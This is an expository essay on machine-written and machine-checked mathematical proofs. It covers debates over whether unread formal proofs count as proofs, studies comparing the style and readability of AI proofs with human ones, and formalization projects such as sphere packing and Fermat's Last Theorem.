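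The kind of trust involved also matters. Someone who runs a proof assistant has to trust the software and hardware, but not whoever produced the proof. This is better than taking someone's word that the theorem is true, but it falls short of seeing for oneself why it is true.

### The 1979 argument revived

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, returned to the subject after OpenAI's mass release of papers in October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they write that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". Their three reasons concern the definitions, the checking software and the usefulness of the result.

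DeMillo and Lipton's example of a problem with definitions is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, every count doubles and the answer is 4. For a picture frame, it is 0. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton doubt that an AI system writing its own formal definitions will get them right.

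Another program could not catch the mismatches that a kernel misses either. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that to check mechanically whether a formal statement matches the informal question, someone would first have to write the question formally. They would then need to check whether this new version matches the informal question, so a person has to make the judgment at some point.

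However, that person has to understand the statement, not the proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that wrongly allows zeros in Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The system could then "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A reader of the formal statement could spot the mistake without reading the proof. Reading the definitions too can take far more work, but usually much less than following the proof.

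DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. They point to a series of bugs found in Lean in the summer of 2026, and report that Lean accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An independent checker missed the error too. The bugs were real, and *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) cites a postmortem of one kernel bug that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published on August 1.

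These failures are a good reason not to treat a single check as infallible. But people also found the bugs, discussed them in public and traced their causes, much as De Millo and colleagues said mathematicians correct one another. A social process can therefore correct proof assistants too, and a repair to a kernel improves every later check. It is also fairer to compare a fallible kernel with real readers, who missed Kempe's mistake for 11 years, than with an ideal one. The four-color theorem had passed a formal check years before De Millo and Lipton predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

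Their last reason would apply even if the definitions and the software were perfect. They ask what use an unreadable proof would be. Mathematicians value proofs because they can take techniques from them, and a student who can't get a new idea out of a manuscript has gained nothing. As a test, they invite developers to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions. Getting in would be easy because the society accepts all reasonable abstracts. This is a sensible test of whether anybody understands a proof, but a speaker could fail it even if the proof was correct.

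### What truth alone can do

The first argument for a checked proof that nobody has read is that it settles whether a statement is true. In *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a blog post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow starts by observing that without a proof people don't know this. Once they know, they can stop looking for counterexamples, or stop trying to prove something false. They can also use the theorem in other proofs, since those proofs depend on the theorem being true, not on anyone understanding why it is.

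Mathematicians often prove results that begin "if this conjecture is true". A proof of the conjecture makes every such result unconditional, so an engineer or mathematician who needs one no longer has to worry about the assumption. That is useful even though, as DeMillo and Lipton fairly point out, these results remain sound whether or not anyone settles the conjecture, and nobody systematically goes back to delete the "if".

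People already rely on theorems in this way. In *the four color theorem* (2009), Lipton wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof without first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken's modesty. This is an ordinary way to form beliefs, and often a good one. But someone who accepts a theorem on those grounds can hardly say that a computer check provides none. DeMillo and Lipton grant near the end of their 2026 paper that Lean verifications are one of several grounds for rational inference.

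In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) compares proofs with programs. A neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess or tell cats from dogs, though nobody can explain how from its numbers. People still call it a program because it runs and does the job. By analogy, a formal derivation is still a proof if it establishes the theorem. The comparison works for establishing that a theorem is true, but less well for other purposes. A program that wins at chess satisfies someone who wants to win, but a derivation only partly satisfies a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem holds.

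The value of knowing that a result is true also depends on what people believed before. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit, verified or not verified. In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries a full bit only if both answers seemed equally likely. If people were already 99% sure, it carries about 0.08 bits on average. Fortnow asks whether readers would be satisfied with a Lean-checked proof that P ≠ NP if they could not understand it. P ≠ NP is, roughly, the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and most experts already believe it. Such a proof would remove the remaining doubt, but the experts mostly hope to learn why the claim is true. On a question that divides experts, a bare answer would teach them much more. Even a single bit could be worth a lot if years of work depended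 on the answer.

A formal proof also contains more than the verdict that a theorem is true. A commenter on Fortnow's post recalled that after Terence Tao and others had formalized a recent proof, someone suggested an improvement to a small early step. The team could make the change in the formal version and immediately get a better constant in the final theorem. That team understood its proof, but people could also change an assumption in a proof they didn't understand and see which steps fail.

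Klainerman, who welcomes AI proofs as a way to validate discoveries, gives an example of how much a proof can leave unexplained. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained which equations can be solved this way by studying the symmetries of their solutions. His theory transformed algebra, and Klainerman says that Abel's proof is essentially forgotten. Abel's result was still enough for mathematicians to stop looking for a general formula, but they needed Galois's theory to explain why x⁵ − 2 = 0 has a solution in roots and x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 does not.

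### Not a proof, or a proof of limited value

Some of the disagreement is about the word "proof", but the choice of word has practical consequences. If a checked derivation that nobody understands is not a proof, the statement is still a conjecture. Authors who rely on it should present their results as conditional, and a prize for proving it should remain open. If the derivation is a proof of limited value, authors can cite the statement as a theorem, and the remaining task is to explain it. A prize committee could reach either conclusion, depending on what it meant to reward. Gamburd quotes the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, as saying that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

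Mathematicians have treated the four-color theorem as a theorem with an unsatisfying proof. They rely on it, and some keep looking for a better argument. This does not prove that "proof" is the right word, and the case differs from a proof that nobody understands, because the people who built the four-color proofs understood the overall strategy. But calling such a derivation a proof did not prevent anyone from saying that an explanation was missing. Refusing to call it a proof makes it harder to say that people have gained good reason to believe the statement and permission to build on it.

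The arguments against unread proofs are therefore much stronger as arguments about value. Weatherall and Wolfson give good reasons to think that mathematics needs more than correct derivations, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that students need ideas they can use. Someone can accept both points and still regard the theorem as established, provided that people have checked the statement and have good reason to trust the software. Klainerman treats establishing a theorem and understanding its proof as stages of the same work. If an AI system gave him a complete proof that he found interesting, he would try to digest it, identify its main ideas and develop them into methods that work on other problems.

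## How machine-written proofs compare with human ones

Klainerman would like to digest AI systems' proofs, but Tao finds that they often dwell on trivialities and rush the new part. Other experts have similar complaints. However, experts may look harder for faults when they know a machine wrote the text. A few groups have compared machine-written and human proofs more systematically, by counting what each proof cites, having referees grade anonymous submissions, or having other AI systems score the proofs.

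### Euclid proved again

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook of geometry and number theory from about 300 BC. The book suits the purpose because it is self-contained. Euclid starts with 132 definitions, five postulates (for example, that a straight line can join any two points) and five common notions (for example, that things equal to the same thing equal each other), and derives each proposition from these and earlier propositions. Thomas Heath's English translation notes what each proof relies on, so the team could use it as the human baseline.

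For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. It had to write a step-by-step proof and list every item it used. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, went through it once each. All three were almost certainly trained on Euclid's proofs, so when a model's proof differed from his, it was probably not because the model lacked knowledge of his proof.

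The team compared citations using the *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a human proof cites propositions 1, 2 and 3, and an AI proof cites 2, 3, 4 and 5. Together they cite five different propositions and share two, so their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. If a second AI proof cites 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, it shares four out of five with the first AI proof, which gives 0.8. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

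In the experiment, two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus proof and Heath's.

| | Heath's Euclid | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Citations in the whole book | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Share of citations that go to foundations | 13% | about 40% | about 40% | about 47% |
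| Proofs by a different route from Heath's | (baseline) | 27% | 7% | 35% |

The gap between 0.68 and 0.37 exaggerates how differently Opus reasons. Heath's proofs cite four items on average, while Opus's cite nearly eight. A list of eight that included all four of Heath's would still score only 0.5. The models were also told to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many definitions and common notions unstated. An AI judge found that 68% of the Opus proofs followed Heath's line of argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were. Another 5% cited the same items as Heath.

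Li and colleagues call the AI style "building from the ground up". They say the models argue from foundations where a person would cite a later, more established result. The percentages in the table support this, but Opus also cited more propositions than Heath did, about 2,100 compared with 1,600. It cited foundations about 1,400 times, compared with Heath's 250.

The proofs that took a different route are better evidence. On average, 47% of the items that only the Opus proof cited were ones that Heath's citations depended on, directly or indirectly, so Opus was often working from more basic material where Euclid used results already proved from it. Its extra citations also depended on one another more often than Heath's did, and Li and colleagues suspect this gives readers more to keep track of.

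Opus took a different route more often on harder propositions. It did so 10% of the time where Heath's proof was shortest and 69% of the time where it was longest. Longer proofs leave more room for alternatives.

### Proposition 5.18

Opus and Heath had no citations in common for Euclid's Proposition 5.18. The proposition is that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. For example, 6 is to 4 as 9 is to 6, so 10 is to 4 as 15 is to 6. A modern student would write the ratios as fractions and add 1 to each. Euclid could not do this because he compared magnitudes, such as lengths and areas, and did not treat their ratios as numbers.

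The proof in Heath argues by contradiction, using three earlier propositions. Suppose the conclusion is false. Then a + b is to b as c + d is to some magnitude x that is smaller or larger than d. Proposition 5.17, the converse of 5.18, turns this into

a : b = (c + d − x) : x

But a is also to b as c is to d. By 5.11, two ratios that equal a third equal each other, so

(c + d − x) : x = c : d

If x is smaller than d, then c + d − x is larger than c. By 5.14, x must then be larger than d, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out a larger x.

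The AI proof went back to Euclid's definition of equal ratios. Under that definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, mc is larger than nd whenever ma is larger than nb, and likewise for equal and smaller.

This can be checked directly from the definition. If n is larger than m, subtracting mb from both m(a + b) and nb reduces their comparison to that of ma with (n − m)b. By hypothesis, mc compares with (n − m)d in the same way. Adding md to both of these gives the comparison of m(c + d) with nd, as required. If n is not larger than m, then m(a + b) is always larger than nb, and m(c + d) is larger than nd.

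A modern reader may well find the direct proof more enlightening, because it shows that adding b to a only changes how many copies of b to count. It also avoids a gap in Euclid's argument, which assumes that the magnitude x exists, though he never proves this for magnitudes in general. Starting from foundations can therefore make a proof clearer, but it becomes tiresome when the proof rebuilds a dozen theorems that every reader already knows.

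### How far the Euclid result reaches

Instructions alone did little to change the habit. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer mature, previously proved propositions, the effect was 0.047 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. Giving the model a separate table of theorem statements from earlier books brought its citations about 0.2 standard deviations closer to Heath's, but foundations still made up 42% to 48% of what it cited. The team suggests that training models on human proofs or rewarding them for citing established results might work better.

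Heath is the only human author in the comparison. Two modern mathematicians who proved all 465 propositions under the same rules might differ from him as much as Opus did, and from each other too. The figure of 0.68 comes from comparing one model with itself, which should produce similar work. Li's team reports that different models also resembled one another more than they resembled Heath. But the share of new routes ranged from 7% for Fable to 35% for GPT-6 Astra, so the models also differ in their habits.

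An AI judge also did most of the classifying. Two members of the team reviewed all 29 errors it flagged in the Opus proofs and confirmed 26. They also checked 18 of the 371 Opus proofs it classed as taking a different route, and agreed with the judge on all 18, though they found four borderline.

The team expects proofs that cite results from much earlier in the book to be harder to read. The typical Opus citation pointed 61 places back, against 38 in Heath. Part of this distance doesn't make the proofs harder to read, because the measure puts every postulate and common notion at the beginning, and readers of Euclid know those by heart. But Opus's citations from one proposition to another also reached further back, which could make its proofs harder to follow. Nobody in the experiment read the proofs to learn from them, however, and a modern paper relies on far more prior knowledge than Euclid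 does.

### Referees read research proofs

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, tested AI systems on ten mathematics questions from their own unpublished research. They posted the questions in February 2026 and let anyone try them for a week. They did not check how much human help the systems had or formally grade the answers. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's seemed correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's.

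Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models had together solved maybe eight of the ten problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The bad proofs cited published results as if these were stronger than they are, or contained a crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation. Because Litt was describing everything the models wrote, including the failures, his remark is better evidence of how much work it took to find the correct proofs than of how readable those proofs were.

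In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and collected 39 answers. Thirty experts refereed the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. The editors judged 17 answers, spread across the seven problems that Tao counted, to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions.

A badly written proof could still pass, because the organizers had told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Referees commented on the writing separately, and their remarks on the proofs that passed varied widely.

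| Problem and system | Verdict | Referees on the writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Minor revisions | Good, perhaps slightly above a typical human solution |
| 1, UCLA's system | Minor revisions | Sometimes too pedantic to follow |
| 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Essentially flawless | "Not well written", with the concepts behind the proof removed |
| 7, ProofCouncil | Essentially flawless | Close to what a mathematician would write |
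| 7, UCLA's system | Minor revisions | Far too long, and below the standard for publication |

The UCLA system ran on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the same model could produce both the best and the most pedantic of the proofs that passed on Problem 1. The organizers add that the reports repeatedly described proofs that treated routine steps meticulously and the hardest ones vaguely. In an answer to Problem 9, the UCLA system justified a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". In an answer to Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro covered easy material at length and then dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph. These reports, from referees in many fields, independently support Tao's complaint.

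Poor exposition could also hide a good idea. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved Problem 5 differently from the human authors and along the way proved something somewhat stronger than they had. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless but still wanted the role of its most important lemma explained before the lemma was proved.

Failing to cite a source is unfair and can also make a proof harder to understand, as the answers to Problem 2 show. All four followed the outline of a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil adapted parts of the paper almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it. A citation could have led readers to Schwartz's own explanation. They would have needed that help, because none of the four answers included a figure, and the referees thought figures were necessary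 in this subject.

The referees knew that every answer came from a machine, and the organizers included no human proofs. A referee who judged one answer slightly better than typical human writing was therefore comparing it with papers they remembered. A stricter test would include human proofs disguised in the same format and have referees grade the exposition of both.

### Exposition gets its own score

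First Proof tested five systems on ten more problems in October 2026. This time, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). ProofCouncil, by then using newer models, did best. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the system passed nine of the ten problems and received full marks for exposition on four. But about a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition, according to First Proof (2026).

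Citations had improved substantially since June, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate ones, compared with seven for ProofCouncil, which builds on that model. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, against $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, though it also produced two more correct answers. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the success rates of the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes also make it impossible to use the batches to measure how fast exposition is improving. The October scores do show that the best system could write up some research proofs very well, but did not do so reliably.

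### Can software grade a proof?

Thirty experts cannot referee every proof that AI systems produce. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used 382 mathematics competition problems to look for qualities of proofs that software could measure. They compared two models on a problem only when both had solved it, because weaker models often wrote elegant proofs that were wrong.

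A strong AI model shortened each proof as far as possible without changing the argument, and the conciseness score was the original word count divided by the new one. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5, which was the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least concise model. An AI judge also compared proofs in pairs, deciding which needed less heavy calculation and which was easier to follow.

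The remaining two measures describe a model's range. For diversity, each model solved a problem four times, and the judge sorted the correct solutions by technique. If a fraction p₁ of the solutions used the first technique, p₂ the second and so on, the score was the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Four solutions score 0 if they all use one technique, about 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and about 1.39 if each uses a different one. Adaptivity was the ability to solve a problem by a method the user requested, which matters to a student who has to practise that method.

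Most of these measures were only weakly related to how often a model was right, so a high success rate is a poor guide to how a model writes. Prompting could make proofs more concise, less computational or simpler, often with a moderate drop in correctness. In the Euclid experiment, by contrast, asking GPT-6 Astra to change what it cited had almost no effect. Perhaps users can influence a model's wording and choice of method more easily than the level from which it starts, though the two teams set very different tasks.

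Petrov and colleagues call their measures proxies. Except for adaptivity, they do not claim that a higher score is better for everyone, since experts and beginners want different amounts of detail. The measures can also fail to capture whether a proof explains why its theorem is true. The induction proof about sums of odd numbers is short, involves little calculation and is easy to follow, so it would probably score well on all three measures for single proofs, even though D'Alessandro finds it unenlightening.

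### Making formal proofs reusable

Formal proofs by AI systems can also be hard to reuse, because the systems only have to produce proofs that pass the kernel's check, whether or not they are organized for later use. Suppose a generated Lean proof establishes nearly the same inequality three times with different numbers. A person tidying it would prove a general version as a separate lemma and cite it three times. The proof would be shorter, and other people could use the lemma.

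*Proof-Refactor* (2026) automates this kind of tidying. The system picks out fragments of a generated proof, designs general lemmas to replace them, proves those lemmas and repairs the original proof to fit them. On proofs of problems from the Putnam competition for university students, it outperformed a strong baseline, most clearly in structure, reuse, lemma statements and human readability. Baudart and Lelarge's *Library Before Proof* (2026) has a similar aim for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

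This is roughly what Euclid did when he turned steps he would need again into numbered propositions. If AI systems can do it well after a proof is written, building from the ground up may be a fault of first drafts that a second pass can correct. But the Putnam problems are self-contained. In research, people also have to decide which lemmas belong in a shared library and how to fit them with what is already there, which is part of Tao's canonicalization stage.

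### Testing readers as well as texts

The Euclid experiment, First Proof and Petrov's benchmark all judged proofs without testing what anyone had learned from them. Petrov and colleagues mention a study by Collins and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. It found that how correct an AI system's answers were and how helpful people found them were related but could differ substantially. But a person can find an answer helpful and still be unable to use the idea in it.

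Proposition 5.18 would suit a small experiment. Researchers could give half a class the proof by contradiction and the other half the direct proof, each with the earlier results it needs. They could then ask the students to adapt the proof they had read to show that a is to a + b as c is to c + d, and compare how many succeeded and how long they took. A third group could read one of the proofs and question an AI system about it, which would test whether AI explanations help. The results might depend on the students' background, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with experts and with harder theorems.

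The evidence on readability is mixed so far, with experts finding some AI proofs as clear as ordinary mathematical writing and others barely tolerable. Their most consistent complaint was too much detail on easy steps and too little on hard ones. Judging by the Euclid experiment, AI proofs also tend to be longer and to spell out more of their foundations, at least in elementary mathematics. Neither finding depends on what mathematicians value, since a journal could receive the same correct but unreadable proof and either send it back for rewriting or print it as it stands.

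The way mathematicians ran these tests is slightly better evidence of what they value. In June, First Proof's referees could not fail a correct proof for bad exposition, but by October they were scoring exposition separately. Yet the headline of the October press release gave the number of problems the systems had solved, and weak exposition came last among the key findings.

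## Computer checking of theorems already proved

Theorems that already had accepted proofs best show the effect of checking by itself. If mathematicians understand such a theorem better or worse afterwards, the cause is the checking or how people did it, not an unfamiliar new proof.

### Checks led by people

In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on very large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain, but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof formally. It ran from 2003 to 2014, and the final paper had 22 authors.

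Most of Flyspeck's improvements to the argument came before the computer checked it. Hales rewrote the proof as a *blueprint*, a version in ordinary language broken into small steps that people can formalize one at a time. The rewritten proof divided up space in a simpler way, and the team published a list of mistakes in the original. But the proof still relied on big calculations, so it probably did little more than the original to explain why no packing of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges.

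The Liquid Tensor Experiment did more for understanding. Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem that supports condensed mathematics, their new framework for combining algebra with topology. Scholze had slight doubts about the proof and suspected that nobody else had checked the details, so in December 2020 he challenged Lean's users to check it. *Why formalize mathematics?*, by Patrick Massot, an expert in formalized mathematics, explains that the argument needed only a small part of the framework, which made a complete check from the axioms feasible. The team confirmed the hardest part in about six months and finished in July 2022. *What formalized mathematics is all about* (Topaz, 2024) counts about 12 main contributors and 30 in all.

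Scholze had found the proof too complicated to hold in his head. While answering the formalizers' questions, he realized that it works by turning a problem about real numbers, where a helpful geometric property called convexity is missing, into one about whole numbers, where it is present. Johan Commelin, who led the team, also found a way to avoid one piece of advanced theory. This is good evidence that formalizing a proof can help someone understand it, though Scholze had co-written the proof, and he learned from months of conversation rather than from the computer's confirmation that it was correct.

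The project also benefited other mathematicians. It ran into an awkward feature in how Mathlib, Lean's shared library, defined a group, and *A formalization of the change of variables formula for integrals in mathlib* (2022) reports that the maintainers changed the definition as a result. *Categorical Foundations of Formalized Condensed Mathematics* (2024) describes contributors' work to build condensed mathematics into Mathlib itself.

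The proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture took only three weeks to check. The conjecture concerns a set A of strings of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. If A is a subgroup, the sum of any two members is also a member. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved in November 2023 that if there are at most K times as many distinct sums as members of A, then 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A are enough to cover A. Tao organized the formalization immediately, and Topaz counts about 30 contributors.

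The commenter on Fortnow's post was apparently recalling Jyun-Jie Liao's later improvement, which reduced the exponent from 12 to 11. For K = 2, this lowers the number of copies from 8,192 to 4,096. Some of the team clearly understood the proof well enough to adapt it. But a volunteer could formalize one lemma from the blueprint without knowing the rest, so the 30 contributors may not all have understood the theorem.

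In all three projects, one of the people who had proved the theorem wanted the check and was available to explain the argument. The projects are also famous because they succeeded. A formalization that stalled and taught nobody anything would be much less likely to become known.

### The sphere-packing project

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved Kepler's problem in eight dimensions, and a week later she and four collaborators solved it in 24. The best eight-dimensional arrangement, called E₈, fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that any function satisfying certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density of every packing. Viazovska constructed a function that gives a limit of exactly π⁴/384, so no packing can be denser. This work won her a Fields Medal.

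The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, a history by the project's maintainers, describes how the formalization began. Sidharth Hariharan, a student visiting Lausanne, met Viazovska in November 2023 after a lecture by Kevin Buzzard. He hoped to learn her proof from her by formalizing it. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint herself. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, supplied a more algebraic argument for the last step, which the team adopted because it looked easier to formalize. The team opened the project to the public in June 2025 and later held weekly "packathons".

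That autumn Math Inc, a start-up, offered the help of its AI system, Gauss. Gauss filled 30 gaps, including a version of an integral that the team had been struggling with for months. Then the company stopped writing to the team. On January 30, 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and asked for help with dimension 24. When Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

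Gauss needed five days for the 8-dimensional proof. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, before tidying cut it to 60,000. Gauss then took two weeks to formalize the 24-dimensional proof. Math Inc reports in *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) that the two proofs together came to about 200,000 lines, down from 500,000 at their longest. The project's leaders confirmed that Gauss had not altered their definitions or added axioms, and announced the result jointly with the company in February.

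### What makes a lemma reusable

Several of Lean's users were unhappy with the code even though it was correct. A small invented example shows why. Suppose a proof needs the fact that if 6 divides two whole numbers a and b, then 6 divides a + b. Write a = 6m and b = 6n. Then

a + b = 6m + 6n = 6(m + n)

This is fine for one proof. But the argument uses only the distributive law, so the same line proves that if any d, not just 6, divides a and b, it divides a + b. This general lemma holds in any number system where the distributive law does, and also for polynomials. For example, x − 1 divides both x² − 1 and x³ − 1, so it divides their sum, x³ + x² − 2.

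A lemma also has to use the library's vocabulary. Suppose an AI system invents the word "sixish" for a number that equals 6 times a whole number, and proves that the sum of two sixish numbers is sixish. The kernel will accept the proof, but someone searching Mathlib's theorems on divisibility will not find the result, and those theorems do not apply to sixish numbers until someone proves that "sixish" means "divisible by 6". Programmers call the collection of small theorems that connect a definition to everything else its API.

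In the thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, wrote that people had made all the key definitions. An AI tool he used counted 161 new ones in Gauss's code, mostly basic and generally without an API. One exception was the width of a cusp, roughly how far certain highly symmetric functions run before they repeat. Gauss had defined it only for groups of 2-by-2 matrices of whole numbers with determinant 1, although Mathlib already had a definition that also covered real matrices. Birkbeck suspected that AI systems have difficulty working more generally than their current goal requires.

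The same thread shows how shortening code can remove reusable results. Gauss had proved a general result about modular forms that the main theorem did not need, and the pass that shortened the code deleted it. When Birkbeck mentioned that he eventually wanted the result in Mathlib, the company restored it within the hour.

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, calls the work of turning one-off code into library mathematics "canonization". In a passage that Bessis quotes, Kontorovich says the result must be "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest", and that meeting these requirements can change the definitions and even the statement of the theorem. Canonization therefore involves mathematical thinking as well as tidying code. To generalize the lemma about 6, for example, someone has to notice which facts the proof uses.

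### Whether the finished proof was worth much

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the bare formalization "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team had wanted to understand the theorem better and to build a library for later work. Avigad borrows the phrase "drive-by proving" for what Math Inc did. The announcement worried him because the company might take credit for a success that rested on almost two years of work, mostly by young researchers, or might declare the project finished, leaving nobody with a reason to improve the code. Avigad was Hariharan's doctoral adviser, so he was not a neutral observer, but he also directs an institute that promotes these technologies and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

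Massot went much further, predicting that AI companies, and Math Inc especially, would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland that will never be able to sustain life again" (quoted in Baez 2026, *AI and formalization*). He thought mathematicians would then never get the improved understanding they had hoped for from formalization, and he advised young people to choose "less shiny projects". Baez proposed that powerful mathematicians keep stressing understanding and reward those who pursue it.

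Math Inc described its completion of the eight-dimensional proof as an accident. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc told Scientific American, for *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that a very small team had stopped contributing so that it could improve Gauss, had tested Gauss on the proof, and was astonished when Gauss completed all of it. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said. Hariharan's team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work that Gauss finished. In its announcement, Math Inc agreed that work remains after a proof compiles, and called organizing and maintaining formal knowledge the harder problem.

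Both sides knew the code needed work, because Gauss had produced code with similar problems before. In September 2025, Gauss formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. Users in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025) soon found a duplicated lemma and others that followed trivially from Mathlib. One user searched the code for the two Lean commands that people normally use to organize new concepts and found neither.

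Massot's prediction has not come true for this project so far. Math Inc shared the credit and promised to help with the code, and the leaders went on revising it. Poiroux is a co-author of their April paper. *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, published by her university, EPFL, credits the team with the blueprint and Gauss with a decisive role in finishing. But these researchers had already worked on the project for two years. Massot was worried about people deciding whether to start such a project, and nobody has counted how many changed their minds.

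The check had a mixed effect on explanation. Viazovska's paper and the blueprint are as readable as before, and the revision may yet produce a good library. For a time, though, the check made the formal proof harder to understand. In April, Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely Gauss's code followed their planned proof. They also found that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up, which reduced it from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

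### Fermat's Last Theorem

Later in 2026, companies checked much larger proofs.

| Theorem | Time the AI system took | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | 5 days | 60,000 after tidying, including the team's own code |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | 2 weeks | About 120,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | About 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | About 43.1 million |

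Mathlib, which more than 600 people had built since 2017, had about 2 million lines when Math Inc made its announcement. But Kontorovich points out in a set of slides that line counts no longer indicate how long a formalization took, because language models write code so fast.

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. A reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and he published a corrected proof in 1995. The proof starts by supposing that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has a solution in positive whole numbers for some prime p of at least 5. From this solution, mathematicians build the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, showed that every curve of this type corresponds to a modular form. Kenneth Ribet had already shown that this curve would lead to a modular form of a particular kind, but no form of that kind exists, so the equation has no such solution.

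Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of agents running the company's model Claude formalized a simplified version of this argument. People occasionally advised the agents on priorities. The agents drew on Mathlib and on a formalization that Buzzard had been leading at Imperial College London since 2024, and the company credits both. A year earlier, someone had asked Buzzard how he would feel if Math Inc formalized the theorem before he did, and he replied, "I would be elated!" He called Anthropic's result extraordinary and said that AI-written formal proofs were now robust enough to build on.

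That is a real advance on the prime number theorem code, though the comment is one that Anthropic chose to publish. The company's technical companion, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, says that most of the code is not yet ready to be added to Mathlib. The agents also proved several deep theorems, including Ribet's, only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. A number theorist who wanted the general versions would have to extend the code.

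Even the route through the proof was not obvious from the finished code. One step might have come from either of two related arguments that Barry Mazur published in the 1970s. After agents completed that step, a human reviewer commented on it, and Claude had to reread the formal statements to work out which argument the agents had followed. It concluded that they had used the 1977 argument, not the one people usually cite.

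The check barely changed how mathematicians explain Fermat's Last Theorem. They had been lecturing and writing books about it for thirty years. Anthropic also released a written guide to the formal proof and said that formal proofs should not replace readable ones. Anthropic received the credit for the first complete check, but Buzzard's project can still earn credit for putting definitions and theorems in a form that others can use, if people value that work.

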